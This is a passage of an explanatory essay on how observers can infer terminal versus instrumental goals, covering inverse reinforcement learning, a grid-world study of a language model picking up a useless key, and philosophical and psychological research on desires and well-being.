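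- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants at any moment is to do exactly what she is doing.
- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her eat vegetables anyway.
- She wants to do anything except what she is doing, and she always picks the option she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation of Alice's choices doesn't help identify her goals. Each of the absurd explanations requires little more than a description of what she does, while a realistic one has to specify how much each bias affects her, and a bias's effect can vary from case to case. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

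Every realistic explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person has the opposite goals and a planner that works against them. Mirror Alice wants to be ill but reliably fails. She would behave like Alice in every possible environment, so changing the environment can't show which explanation is right. The mirror explanation is also about as simple as the realistic one.

Armstrong and Mindermann say the argument that realistic explanations are more complicated than absurd ones is mostly qualitative, because nobody has written a realistic one down in full. The mirror image doesn't depend on that argument. But nobody believes in Mirror Alice, and people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observing behaviour. For instance, most of us assume that a man who runs after a bus and swears when it leaves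 wanted to catch it. An observer needs some such assumptions before choices can be evidence of goals.

Milder irrationality causes more trouble in practice. If Gregory's man went to CoffeeWorld only because he had failed to update his plans, an observer who assumed he was rational would conclude that he liked awful coffee or wanted something else from the café.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

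If an observer can assume that an agent is rational, they can learn a lot about its goals by changing its surroundings. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. Some of its paths go through another square, y. The agent may want only to reach x, or it may also want to visit y, but less, and pass through it when that adds no steps. After the experimenters move the walls, the agent goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, so it must want y for its own sake.

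Amin and Singh distinguish this sort of uncertainty, which further experiments can remove, from uncertainty about how to write the rewards down. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, never changes what an agent does, so experiments can't detect either change. They also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent agent might do anything.

Amin and Singh give a complete method for an experimenter who can create any environment. The agent first chooses between pairs of states to settle in, until the experimenter knows which state it likes most and which it likes least. The experimenter assigns these states values of 1 and 0. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If it prefers a gamble with a 0.5 chance of the best state, staying is worth at most 0.5,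 and the experimenter next offers a chance of 0.25. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten gambles determine a state's value to within about a thousandth. Because one environment can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Nobody can offer the medical student a coin toss between the best and worst lives she can imagine, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only move walls in a maze of 100 squares. In their simulations, one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the experimenter used only one maze, the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

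Later results show that the variety of environments matters more than the amount of data. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that if rewards depend only on the agent's state, a single environment is sometimes enough, depending on how its states lead to one another. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that in other single environments, even unlimited feedback leaves the rewards uncertain. Across 200 randomly generated layouts, the remaining uncertainty depended on the layout. If vegetables are the only healthy food in Alice's canteen, an observer could watch her eat there for years without learning why she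 chooses them, but might find out within a week at a canteen that also sold healthy ice cream.

### A key that opens nothing

An observer who can't redesign the whole environment can still test one suspected means by removing its purpose. Psychologists do this with rats by spoiling the food that a lever brings, and the student did it in her imagination with her top mark. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did it to a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They doubted that such models meet the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's method, such as that an agent chooses perfectly and behaves consistently in new environments.

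Researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to cross a grid to a goal square one move at a time. The model could see the whole grid as text. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In another version, the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that weren't on a shortest path to the goal, 75% took the model closer to the key.

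The model ignored the useless key in 83% of runs, so it had treated the key mainly as a means. The 75% figure is less striking than it looks because it covers only the 3% or so of moves that were off a shortest path, and perhaps half of those would have led towards the key by chance.

A third version had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half if it had chosen a path at random, though it may have taken that path more often for reasons unrelated to the key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs and in 75.5% on the same grid without a key, a difference that could easily be chance.

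Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that this sometimes competed with the goal they had set. If so, its pursuit of the key resembles acting on a stored value that it hadn't updated, and calling the key a terminal goal would be premature. Researchers could test this by telling the model plainly that the key opens nothing, and by replacing the key with an equally useless cup in other runs. If the model still went out of its way for keys but not for cups, the behaviour would be harder to explain as an oversight.

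The model might also have made some wrong moves because it misread the grid. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained a second program on the model's internal activity to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it, including the positions of the model, the walls and the goal. In ordinary grids without keys, an average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model was trying to reach a different place.

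The reconstructions were rough, with about 70% of squares correct, and simple attempts to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity had no reliable effect. So the researchers can't yet say whether the model uses the map they recovered to choose its actions. But the method gives an observer evidence about the model's beliefs that is separate from its choices.

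## Which goals make a life go well?

An observer who knew everything the student wants for its own sake still wouldn't know whether getting it would be good for her. Philosophers use "well-being" and "welfare" for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.

### Why means don't count

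*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) sets out a simple version of the theory. Each satisfied desire adds to a person's welfare, and each frustrated desire subtracts from it, in proportion to the desire's intensity. The welfare in a life is the sum. Only terminal desires count, so someone who turns on a CD player just to hear the Pixies benefits from hearing the band, not from turning on the player.

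If satisfying a desire for a means also made a life go better, we would count the same good twice. Suppose two people want to hear a concert with an intensity of 10. One lives next door to the hall. The other has to take a bus and then a train, and wants to take each, purely as a means, with an intensity of 5. If every satisfied desire counted, the evening would be worth 10 to the neighbour and 20 to the traveller, even though they hear the same music and the traveller only had a longer journey. Gregory's example of a man who still wants to visit CoffeeWorld after learning that its coffee is awful supports the same point. If he goes, he satisfies a desire, but it's hard to see what he gains.

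*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* stays neutral on whether only terminal desires count towards well-being, partly because instrumental desires are hard to tell from terminal ones and partly because instrumental desires may not exist. Their not existing would be no problem for the restriction to terminal desires. If an instrumental desire is only a terminal desire and a belief, there is no extra desire to leave out. The difficulty of telling them apart does matter in practice, since an adviser who wrongly thinks the student wants a top mark for its own sake will overestimate what the mark would do for her.

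### Desires about other people's lives

Many terminal desires seem to have nothing to do with one's own welfare, which is a problem for the theory that satisfying them makes one's life go better. Philosophers call this the scope problem. In Derek Parfit's example, someone talks to a sick stranger on a train and comes to want, for its own sake, that the stranger recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is cured. The theory implies that the traveller's life has gone better. It also implies that a woman who knowingly injures herself to save others, because that is what she most wants, has done what is best for herself and so has made no sacrifice.

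Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that couldn't happen unless the person existed at the time. This excludes the desire for a stranger's recovery but includes the desire to do one's duty. By this test, a witness who most wants to do her duty, and loses everything by testifying, would still be better off overall.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, argues that philosophers have overlooked part of the structure of desire. They usually describe a desire as a relation between an agent, the thing the agent wants and the strength of the wanting. Barrett adds a target, the person for whose sake the agent wants it:

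D(A, x, s, t): agent A wants x, with strength s, for the sake of t

A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. These desires can be equally strong and differ only in their target, the person for whose sake he wants her to win. Barrett's solution is that something is good for a person to the extent that she terminally wants it for her own sake. The traveller wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, and so gains nothing from the recovery. A mother may want her child to be safe both for the child's sake and for her own, which explains why the child's safety can benefit her too.

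"For its own sake" and "for her sake" therefore mean different things. The first describes a desire that isn't a means to anything else, and the second identifies whom a desire is for. Barrett argues that targets can differ even when both desires are terminal, so we can't do without targets by claiming that the selfish father really wants a warm glow and that his daughter's award is only his means to it. If a friend's child is in danger, you might want the child to survive for the child's sake or for your friend's, and neither desire has to be a means to a further one.

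Another objection is that the solution is circular. Perhaps wanting something for a person's sake just is wanting it because it would be good for her, in which case targets can't explain what is good for her. Barrett answers with the example of a parent who tells her prosperous, debauched son that she wants him to be virtuous, for his sake, even if it makes him worse off. She can therefore want something for his sake without thinking it would raise his welfare.

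The example is persuasive, but targets remain hard to detect, because Barrett treats them as a basic fact about desires and offers no test for them like the ones for terminal goals. The theory also has the uncomfortable consequence that if the student wants dying patients to be calm purely for their sake, her success on the ward adds nothing directly to her welfare, whereas a colleague who wants, for his own sake, to be the one who calms them benefits whenever he succeeds. Barrett could reply that anyone who cares about such work for years comes to want it partly for her own sake as well. That is probably true of most people, but it still means that a devoted doctor benefits directly from her success only if she is not entirely selfless.

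### Desires that came from other people

The student's desire to practise medicine may now be terminal, and she may hold it for her own sake, but it began with her parents. Heathwood counts people's actual desires toward their well-being, whatever the source. In his example, a late-night advertisement makes a man want a vacuum device that cuts hair. If the man is pleased with it when it arrives and stays pleased, Heathwood thinks that he is better off for having it and that it would be paternalistic to object to how he came to want it.

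Heathwood can still explain why such purchases are often a mistake. On his theory, a person benefits from something only if she still wants it while she has it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared some objects of desire to Dead Sea apples, which turn to dust and ashes in the mouth. Products people want only because of clever marketing are often like this. A purchase may also satisfy one desire and frustrate many others. If the gadget is worth 5 to the man and paying for it frustrates desires worth 30, buying it leaves him 25 worse off, even though having it is good in itself.

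Sezer, Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being*, describe a harder case. The tennis player Andre Agassi's father made him take up the game as a small child and demanded perfection. Agassi later wrote that he had internalized his father's voice until it was his own. When he became world number one in 1995, he felt empty, although he had apparently got what he had pursued for most of his life. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes merely being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only wanting something in the second way bears on welfare. Agassi may have wanted the ranking only in the first way. The same may be true of a student who practises taking blood every evening because she would be ashamed not to.

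A theory of actual desires has more trouble with adaptive preferences, where people are genuinely attracted to very little because they never had the chance of more. Informed-desire theories try to fix this by asking what a person would want if she knew more. Peter Railton's 1986 version is the best known. He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie who made no errors in reasoning would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are what is good for him. Railton asks what the informed self would want for the ordinary self because a person who knew everything would have no use for advice or a dictionary.

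On this theory, what is good for the student depends on what she would want for herself if she knew how her parents had dealt with her cello teacher, and also knew in vivid detail what life as a doctor and life as a cellist would be like. The source of her desire doesn't matter in itself. If, knowing all this, she would still choose medicine for her actual, less informed self, then medicine is good for her.

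David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all this information at once. To compare the two lives fairly, the informed student would have to know each from the inside. But part of what it is like to be a cellist who never considered another career is not knowing what other careers are like. The informed student might live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would then have to remember them all together, and it's unclear why her reaction to that strange experience should be reliable. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who had absorbed so much would be very different from the one she was advising. Her preferences might reflect a temperament that the actual student doesn't share, so the student could reasonably ask why those preferences should settle what is good for her.

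*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* criticizes philosophers for bringing in ideal desires as a "deus ex machina" whenever an objection comes up. Barrett points out that ideal desires also don't solve the scope problem, because a perfectly informed traveller would still want the stranger to recover. But one can accept these criticisms and still keep a modest version of Railton's idea. The student can see that she would learn something useful from a month on a surgical ward without having to imagine knowing everything.

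Valerie Tiberius's *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) bases well-being on values instead of single desires. It describes a value as a fairly stable pattern in which a person's desires, feelings and judgments about what matters support one another. On this account, a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils values that suit her and that she can pursue together over time. A value that the student got from her parents can still suit her. Class rank does badly by this standard, even though she wants it and judges her progress by it. If pursuing it makes her anxious and leads her to give up the quartet, it fits neither her feelings nor her other values.

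On objective-list theories, a person's well-being depends less on her attitudes. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, these theories hold that well-being consists in several goods, which may include pleasure and satisfied preferences but also others such as knowledge, love and friendship. Medicine is then good for the student if it brings her goods on the list, no matter who first wanted it for her. This avoids the problem of people who have learned to want too little, but it implies that a life can be good even if the person living it finds nothing in it to care about. Terminal goals still matter on such a theory. Someone who spends time with colleagues only to get promoted doesn't have friends in the relevant sense, so she can't have friendship without wanting it for its own sake.

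### Money, fame and friendship

The psychologists Kasser and Ryan (1993), in *A Dark Side of the American Dream*, found in two studies that college students who put money ahead of their other goals tended to have lower well-being and poorer mental health. In *Further examining the American dream*, Kasser and Ryan (1996) found that adults who gave money, an appealing appearance and social recognition more weight than goals like self-acceptance reported less vitality and more physical symptoms.

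Researchers in this tradition call wealth, fame and image "extrinsic" aspirations, and personal growth, relationships, community and health "intrinsic" ones. These labels sort goals by content, so they don't match the philosophical distinction between instrumental and terminal goals. A miser wants wealth for its own sake, and an athlete may want health only to win. On the standard questionnaire, people rate how important each aspiration is to them, but not what they want it for.

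*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) combined 105 studies, with 70,110 participants in total. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 or −1 means that they match perfectly. Psychologists regard about 0.2 as typical of their field.

| Aspirations | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with ill-being, such as depression |
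|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.24 (95 studies) | −0.11 (44 studies) |
| Extrinsic, rated on their own | 0.07 (67 studies) | 0.07 (31 studies) |
| Extrinsic, relative to all aspirations | −0.22 (14 studies) | 0.23 (7 studies) |

Rated on their own, ambitions for wealth, fame and image went with very slightly higher well-being and, to the same small extent, with higher ill-being, so the two roughly cancel out. A larger cost appears only in the last row, where researchers took each person's average rating of the extrinsic goals and subtracted, or statistically controlled for, her average rating of all her goals. They have a good reason to do this, since some people rate everything highly. But the adjustment also changes what the score measures. If E is a person's average rating for the three extrinsic goals and I her average for the four intrinsic ones, subtraction gives

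relative score = E − (3E + 4I)/7 = 4(E − I)/7

A person can therefore get a high score by wanting money a lot or by caring little about friends. Two students who both rate the extrinsic goals at 5 are equally keen on money, but one who rates the intrinsic goals at 7 will score −1.1, while one who rates them at 3 will score 1.1.

The negative correlation could arise even if wanting money did no harm. When Bradshaw and colleagues used unadjusted ratings, intrinsic goals correlated with well-being at 0.26 and extrinsic goals at 0.07, and the two kinds of goal correlated with each other at 0.24. If both ratings vary equally from person to person, the difference between them should correlate with well-being at

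(0.07 − 0.26) / √(2 − 2 × 0.24) ≈ −0.15

That accounts for most of the −0.22 in the table, and it comes from two positive correlations. Bradshaw and colleagues say extrinsic goals are harmful only when they crowd out intrinsic ones. But people who rated one kind highly tended to rate the other highly too, which would be surprising if crowding out were common, although the way people use rating scales may hide it. There is much stronger evidence that caring about growth and relationships is associated with well-being than that wanting money damages it.

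The data are too limited to support Bradshaw and colleagues' further conclusion that putting extrinsic goals first is harmful "no matter who or where one is". The relative scores came from 2,216 people, and 13 of the 14 studies included North Americans. The estimates for Eastern Europe (−0.13) and Asia (−0.18) were so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. With unadjusted ratings, extrinsic goals were associated with higher well-being in Eastern Europe (0.15) but had no clear association with it in North America (0.03). These results neither confirm nor rule out some researchers' suggestion that wanting money does less harm in poorer economies.

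The correlations also don't show what causes what. Unhappy or insecure people may turn to money and admiration for relief. Only 12 of the 105 studies followed people over time, and only one of those tried to change their aspirations. In that experiment, by Lekes and colleagues, participants learned about the two kinds of goal and reflected on their intrinsic ones every week for a month. Their well-being rose relative to a group given another activity. This is encouraging evidence that thinking about friendship and growth helps, but the experiment didn't test how wanting money more or less affects well-being.

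A further problem is that some of the studies counted feeling close to other people as part of well-being, so people who value relationships will tend to score well almost by definition. A desire-satisfaction theorist could also object that this measure leaves out whether people got what they wanted.

Critics have asked whether the trouble lies in wanting money or in failing to get it. In *Zeroing in on the dark side of the American Dream* (2003), Carol Nickerson, Norbert Schwarz, Ed Diener and Daniel Kahneman compared Americans' financial goals at college with how satisfied they were about two decades later. Those who had wanted wealth more tended to be less satisfied with life, but the difference shrank as household income rose. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that it disappeared among the financially successful. Bradshaw and colleagues' figures are partly consistent with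 this. In unadjusted ratings, well-being correlated at 0.21 with believing one had achieved extrinsic goals and at 0.04 with thinking them important, though contented people may also judge their achievements more generously.

### Goals that fit the person

Two students with the same ambition may hold it for different reasons. In *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being* (1999), Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot proposed that people do better with self-concordant goals, those that fit their developing interests and core values. They expected people to work harder at such goals, achieve more of them, and gain more from each one they achieved.

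The World Database of Happiness describes two of their samples. In one, covered in *Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)*, 169 American students each listed ten things they typically tried to do. In the other, 73 students each named three goals. Both groups took part for about three months and rated how far they pursued each goal because of outside pressure, to avoid guilt or shame, because they believed in it, or because they enjoyed it. The self-concordance score is the sum of the last two ratings minus the sum of the first two. If the student rates her belief in medicine at 8, enjoyment at 7, guilt at 5 and pressure at 4, her score is (8 + 7) − (5 + 4) = 6.

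Sezer and colleagues combined results from 77 reports on self-concordant goals. Self-concordance correlated with well-being at 0.39 and with progress towards the goal at 0.26. When researchers scored people's reasons for pursuing a goal separately, belief and enjoyment correlated with well-being at 0.32, and pressure and guilt at −0.12. Pressure and guilt were unrelated to progress. The results varied widely between studies, and most are correlations between people's own reports. Someone in a good mood may enjoy her goals more, think she is making more progress and rate her life more highly.

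Sheldon and Elliot's most distinctive prediction was that achieving a goal benefits people more when the goal fits them. The evidence for this is poor, though it would explain Agassi's emptiness. In Sheldon and Elliot's own data, the combination of fit and achievement predicted slightly higher well-being in one study (a standardised coefficient of 0.11) and more satisfaction of psychological needs in another (0.21). Sezer and colleagues found three later tests. One gave a similar result (0.19), but that study's model fitted better without the combined effect. Another found no effect, and the third, which was unpublished, found the opposite (−0.19).

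We can also learn less about inherited goals from this research than Agassi's story suggests. On the questionnaire, people report why they pursue a goal now, not where they got it. If the student's parents talked her into medicine and she has come to love it, her goal is self-concordant. A self-concordant goal needn't be terminal either, because people can believe in a goal purely for what it will achieve. The results suggest that guilt and pressure are poor motives for pursuing a goal, which is a reason to worry about introjected goals but not about every goal people get from their families.

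### The paradox of hedonism

Sidgwick thought that choosing goals for the happiness they bring, as someone might after reading these studies, could be self-defeating. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that people who aim too directly at pleasure tend to miss it. He called this the fundamental paradox of egoistic hedonism, the view that each person should seek her own greatest happiness. He thought people enjoy study most fully when curiosity makes them forget themselves. A scholar who keeps checking whether she is enjoying her work in the archive loses the absorption that made it enjoyable.

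Some experiments fit this. Jonathan Schooler and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who tried to feel as happy as possible while listening to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* ended up in a worse mood than people who just listened. But Yuna Ferguson and Sheldon found in 2013 that trying to feel happier helped when the music was cheerful. Trying to feel happier may do harm mainly when the result is likely to disappoint. Experiments with a few minutes of music also can't show what happens to people who organise their whole lives around their own happiness.

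The paradox concerns how to get pleasure, so it doesn't refute hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for people. A hedonist can accept that the best way to get pleasure is to care about other things. Friendship would then be a terminal goal in the student's mind but only a means according to the theory. Sidgwick saw little practical difficulty in this. He thought people could keep happiness as their ultimate standard and still lose themselves in a pursuit.

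If a student visits a confused old man to cheer herself up, she has a reason to leave as soon as a visit stops working, and he may notice. To get the benefits of friendship, she has to want him to be well even when that does nothing for her. In 1984, Railton described a "sophisticated hedonist" who cares about his friends for their own sake and doesn't calculate what they bring him, but who would try to change his way of life if he found that it was making him miserable in the long run.

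His readiness to leave his friends doesn't prove that they were only a means to his happiness. Like the sibling in Yudkowsky's penicillin example, he might give up something he wanted for its own sake because keeping it would mean giving up too much else. If he could leave his friends without missing them, they probably were only a means. If he would still worry about them after he had moved away and become happier, he had acquired a second terminal goal besides his own happiness.
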